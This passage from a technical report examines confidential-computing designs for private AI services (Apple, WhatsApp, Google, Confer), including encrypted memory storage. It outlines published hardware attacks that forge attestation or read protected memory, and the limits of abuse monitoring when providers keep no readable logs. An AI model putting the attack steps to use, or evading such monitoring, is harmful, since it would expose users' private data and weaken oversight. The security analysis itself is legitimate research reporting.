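$$\text{report} = \text{Sign}_{k}\big(H(\text{software}),\; H(\text{public key}),\; \text{random number}\big)$$

Here k is a secret key specific to the chip, and H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The report includes the public key so that nobody between the phone and the server can substitute their own. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.

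Users still have to trust the chip maker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the AMD technology that WhatsApp uses, lists the assumptions: AMD has built no backdoor into its chips, keeps its root keys safe, and has no exploitable flaws in its firmware. Attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. A program with a bug that copies prompts into an error log would pass every check above.

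### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on its devices. Apple set five requirements for the system, which its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* repeated unchanged in June 2026. "Stateless computation" means that a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards. "Enforceable guarantees" means that technical limits, not staff rules, must protect the data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives the example of a load balancer, a machine that distributes traffic between servers. Privacy must not depend on a load balancer that decrypts traffic, because it might expose user data while an engineer is debugging it.

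"No privileged runtime access" means the system has no maintenance interface that would let Apple's engineers bypass the protections. "Non-targetability" means an attacker can't single out one user without attacking the whole system. "Verifiable transparency" means outsiders can check Apple's claims.

To make that possible, Apple publishes the binaries, the finished programs that its servers run. It also gives researchers tools and access to live servers in a special mode. A researcher can search a binary for code that would save prompts or send them elsewhere. Apple's devices accept any server software that Apple has approved, so approval alone would not protect users from Apple. Because the binaries are published, researchers could discover a harmful version, though perhaps only after it had been running for a while. Ernst & Young's *Independent Service Auditor’s Assurance Report* (2026)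 has a narrower scope, covering Apple's controls over the system that provisions the servers.

Apple originally designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the data centres itself, so a user had to trust that it had built no backdoor into its own hardware. In June 2026 it extended the service to machines held by Google in Google's data centres, with Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and a Google security chip. Apple still controls the software. For components that could leak user data, it requires proofs from at least two independent manufacturers, and it keeps a permanent list of all the Google hardware used for the service. Apple said at the launch that it would phase in the full set of protections during the summer preview.

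### WhatsApp, Google and Confer

Three other services use similar designs. One is Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal. Goodin (2026) reported in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* that Confer runs entirely on open-source software, including its language models.

| Service | Hardware | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips, or Intel and Nvidia chips at Google | Published binaries and live research servers |
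| WhatsApp's Private Processing | AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs | Binaries for eligible researchers, but not the models or their standing instructions |
| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD-based protection and Google's own AI chips | A security firm's review of selected parts |
| Confer | A trusted execution environment | Open-source software that users can verify is running |

Google's AI chips do not have a standard trusted execution environment (TEE). Google describes their protection as "comparable to a typical TEE", so the assurance for that part of the system comes from Google itself. The security firm NCC Group covered the architecture and some components in detail in its *Google Private AI Compute Review* (2025). According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), the firm found that timing differences in the relay could be used to identify users under certain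 conditions. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users would obscure the signal.

WhatsApp first used Private Processing for narrow tasks such as summarising unread messages. It now also uses it for whole conversations with an assistant, as PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* describes. Text from these conversations can leave the sealed machine through web search. When the model needs current information, it sends a query in plain text to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity, and it limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries. A single prompt can therefore still send out 500 characters, enough for a diagnosis and an address. Users can see the queries and turn web search off.

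Meta also acknowledges that its Nvidia GPUs do not encrypt their own memory or the link between them when several share a task. It is considering newer chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, that encrypt the link.

### Where a memory would be kept

These designs protect text while a model is using it, but a memory has to last longer. The simplest solution is to keep the memory on the user's device. WhatsApp's server retains nothing between messages, so the phone sends the conversation history again with every request. A longer-term memory could work the same way, with the phone picking out the relevant notes. This arrangement would suit the new Siri. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that the assistant needs deep access to personal data to run errands across apps.

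Confer comes closest of the four to an encrypted persistent memory. It stores encrypted conversations on its servers, and Goodin reports that only the account holder can read them. A saved conversation is not quite a memory in the sense used here, because the system need not add it to later chats, but the same storage could hold notes. A thief or a court that obtained the database would get only unreadable data. However, a user who loses the keys may lose the history too.

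A provider could also let the sealed hardware hold the keys and release them only to approved software. The system could then update a user's memories overnight while their phone was off, as ChatGPT's "dreaming" does. But whoever approves the software would control access to every user's memories, and a new owner of the provider could approve a version that exports them. If each user's device holds the key instead, the device can withhold it from a version that nobody has examined.

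Attestation covers the program that reads the store, but not the disk. Suppose a user deletes "has epilepsy" and the provider secretly keeps the old encrypted file. The provider can't read that file but could return it at the next session, and it would decrypt correctly. To prevent this, the user's device can store a fingerprint of the latest version, and the sealed program can reject any file that doesn't match. Destroying a key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including backups. Deleting a single note this way requires either a separate key for each note or re-encrypting the remaining notes under a new key.

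Sealed hardware does not stop a model from revealing memory in its answers. Gemini could just as easily have put a user's medical history in an email from inside a trusted execution environment, and the attestation would have correctly shown that the expected software was running. The system still needs rules about which records each person or tool may receive.

### Attacks on the hardware

Many recent attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. In simplified notation, a processor stores data m at address a as

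$$c = E_k(a, m)$$

where k is the encryption key. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, nothing else in this formula varies, so the same data at the same address always looks the same in encrypted form. Somebody who can watch the memory can tell when a value repeats. An old value also still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't tell whether it is reading the latest one. An earlier Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it protected far less memory than a cloud server needs.

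In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack they first published in October 2025. Using second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000, they put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. They watched a fully updated Intel machine sign an attestation report, matched the encrypted values they saw to ones they had worked out beforehand, and recovered the signing key. With that key they could sign false reports on any computer. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running a chatbot interface with no protection.

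*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) went further with parts that cost $159. Its interposer discards selected writes, so the old data stays in memory. If it discards the writes Intel's trusted firmware uses to blank a new table of memory addresses, entries prepared by the attacker survive and give the attacker's own virtual machine access to any part of the memory. The researchers used this to give a machine with a backdoor the fingerprint of a legitimate one, and Intel's firmware produced a valid report for it. In the default mode they could also copy a victim's memory in readable form. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that they could then restore the original so that the victim showed no sign of tampering.

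Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) uses only software to extract the secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. *Mior* (2026) shows how a malicious operator can read protected memory on AMD systems or forge attestation reports by redirecting data inside the machine during startup.

| Attack | Technology broken | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
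| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel and AMD, with older DDR4 memory | Physical, with a $50 device |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel and AMD, with current DDR5 memory | Physical, plus control of the server's software |
| EPYC Milan key extraction, May 2026 | AMD | Software only |
| Mior, September 2026 | AMD | Software only |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 memory | One brief visit, plus control of the server's software |

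Intel and AMD do not regard the physical attacks as flaws they have to fix. SecurityWeek reported that both companies placed Battering RAM outside the threats their products are meant to withstand. After TEE.fail, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) stated that AMD planned no mitigations, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left Intel's earlier position unchanged. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors.

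That position is reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker, who can't open a server, but much less reassuring if the threat is the provider. As the AMD primer points out, the design protects against the company that runs the server's software but relies on the company that houses the machine, and these are usually the same company. Users therefore still depend partly on a policy promise that the provider will not tamper with its own servers. This promise is harder to break unnoticed than a promise not to read a log, because tampering takes equipment and physical access to the machine. But De Meulemeester and colleagues note that rogue technicians could get such access, and that law enforcement could compel it.

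Random routing limits the damage from one compromised server. If an attacker has tampered with one server in 1,000, a user with 100 randomly assigned sessions has about a 10% chance of reaching it. A stolen signing key is more dangerous, because it can make an unprotected computer anywhere look genuine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a second signature to show that the machine is in a cloud provider's data centre. Apple's hardware list serves a similar purpose.

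An attacker may also be able to divert a connection after the user's device has checked the right server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the proof to the connection, and none prevented this. WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the affected systems. Meta's October paper includes the identities of authorised servers among the records researchers can audit, which may make it harder to divert users to an unknown machine.

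### Abuse monitoring without readable logs

A provider that can't read conversations can't review them for abuse, but it can run a classifier inside the sealed hardware and have the model refuse dangerous requests. Meta designed Private Processing so that the company can't learn a classifier's result, even from the amount of data the company receives.

This works for single requests, but not for the slow attacks that led Anthropic to require 30-day logs for its strongest models, because the server doesn't retain requests and the anonymous credential hides who sent them. Meta can still limit how many requests each user makes, which would slow down someone trying thousands of variations.

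A provider could detect more by keeping an encrypted history for each account and letting sealed software release only a warning, much as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does for businesses. Outsiders could read the published code to see what triggers a warning and what the warning contains. But the service would no longer be stateless and would have to link each user's requests together.

### Training inside sealed hardware

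Training a model conflicts more directly with not retaining user data. The security company Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that Apple can keep its promise to retain none if the system only runs models, but probably not if it trains them.

Differential privacy could resolve part of this conflict. Users' devices would send encrypted conversations to a protected machine, which would add the noise and release only the new weights. Google's keyboard users have to trust the server to add the noise, but an attested server could prove that it was using published code to do so. The provider would then see neither the conversations nor a version of the model without the noise.

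This would not help people who object to any use of their conversations for training. The system would also have to store conversations until it had enough for a batch, and an attacker who broke into the training machine could read many people's text at once.

A server that receives anonymous contributions also can't limit how often each person takes part, so each device would have to keep its own count. If the server kept the count instead, an operator could restore an old copy of the count and make the server use the same person's data more often than the guarantee allows.
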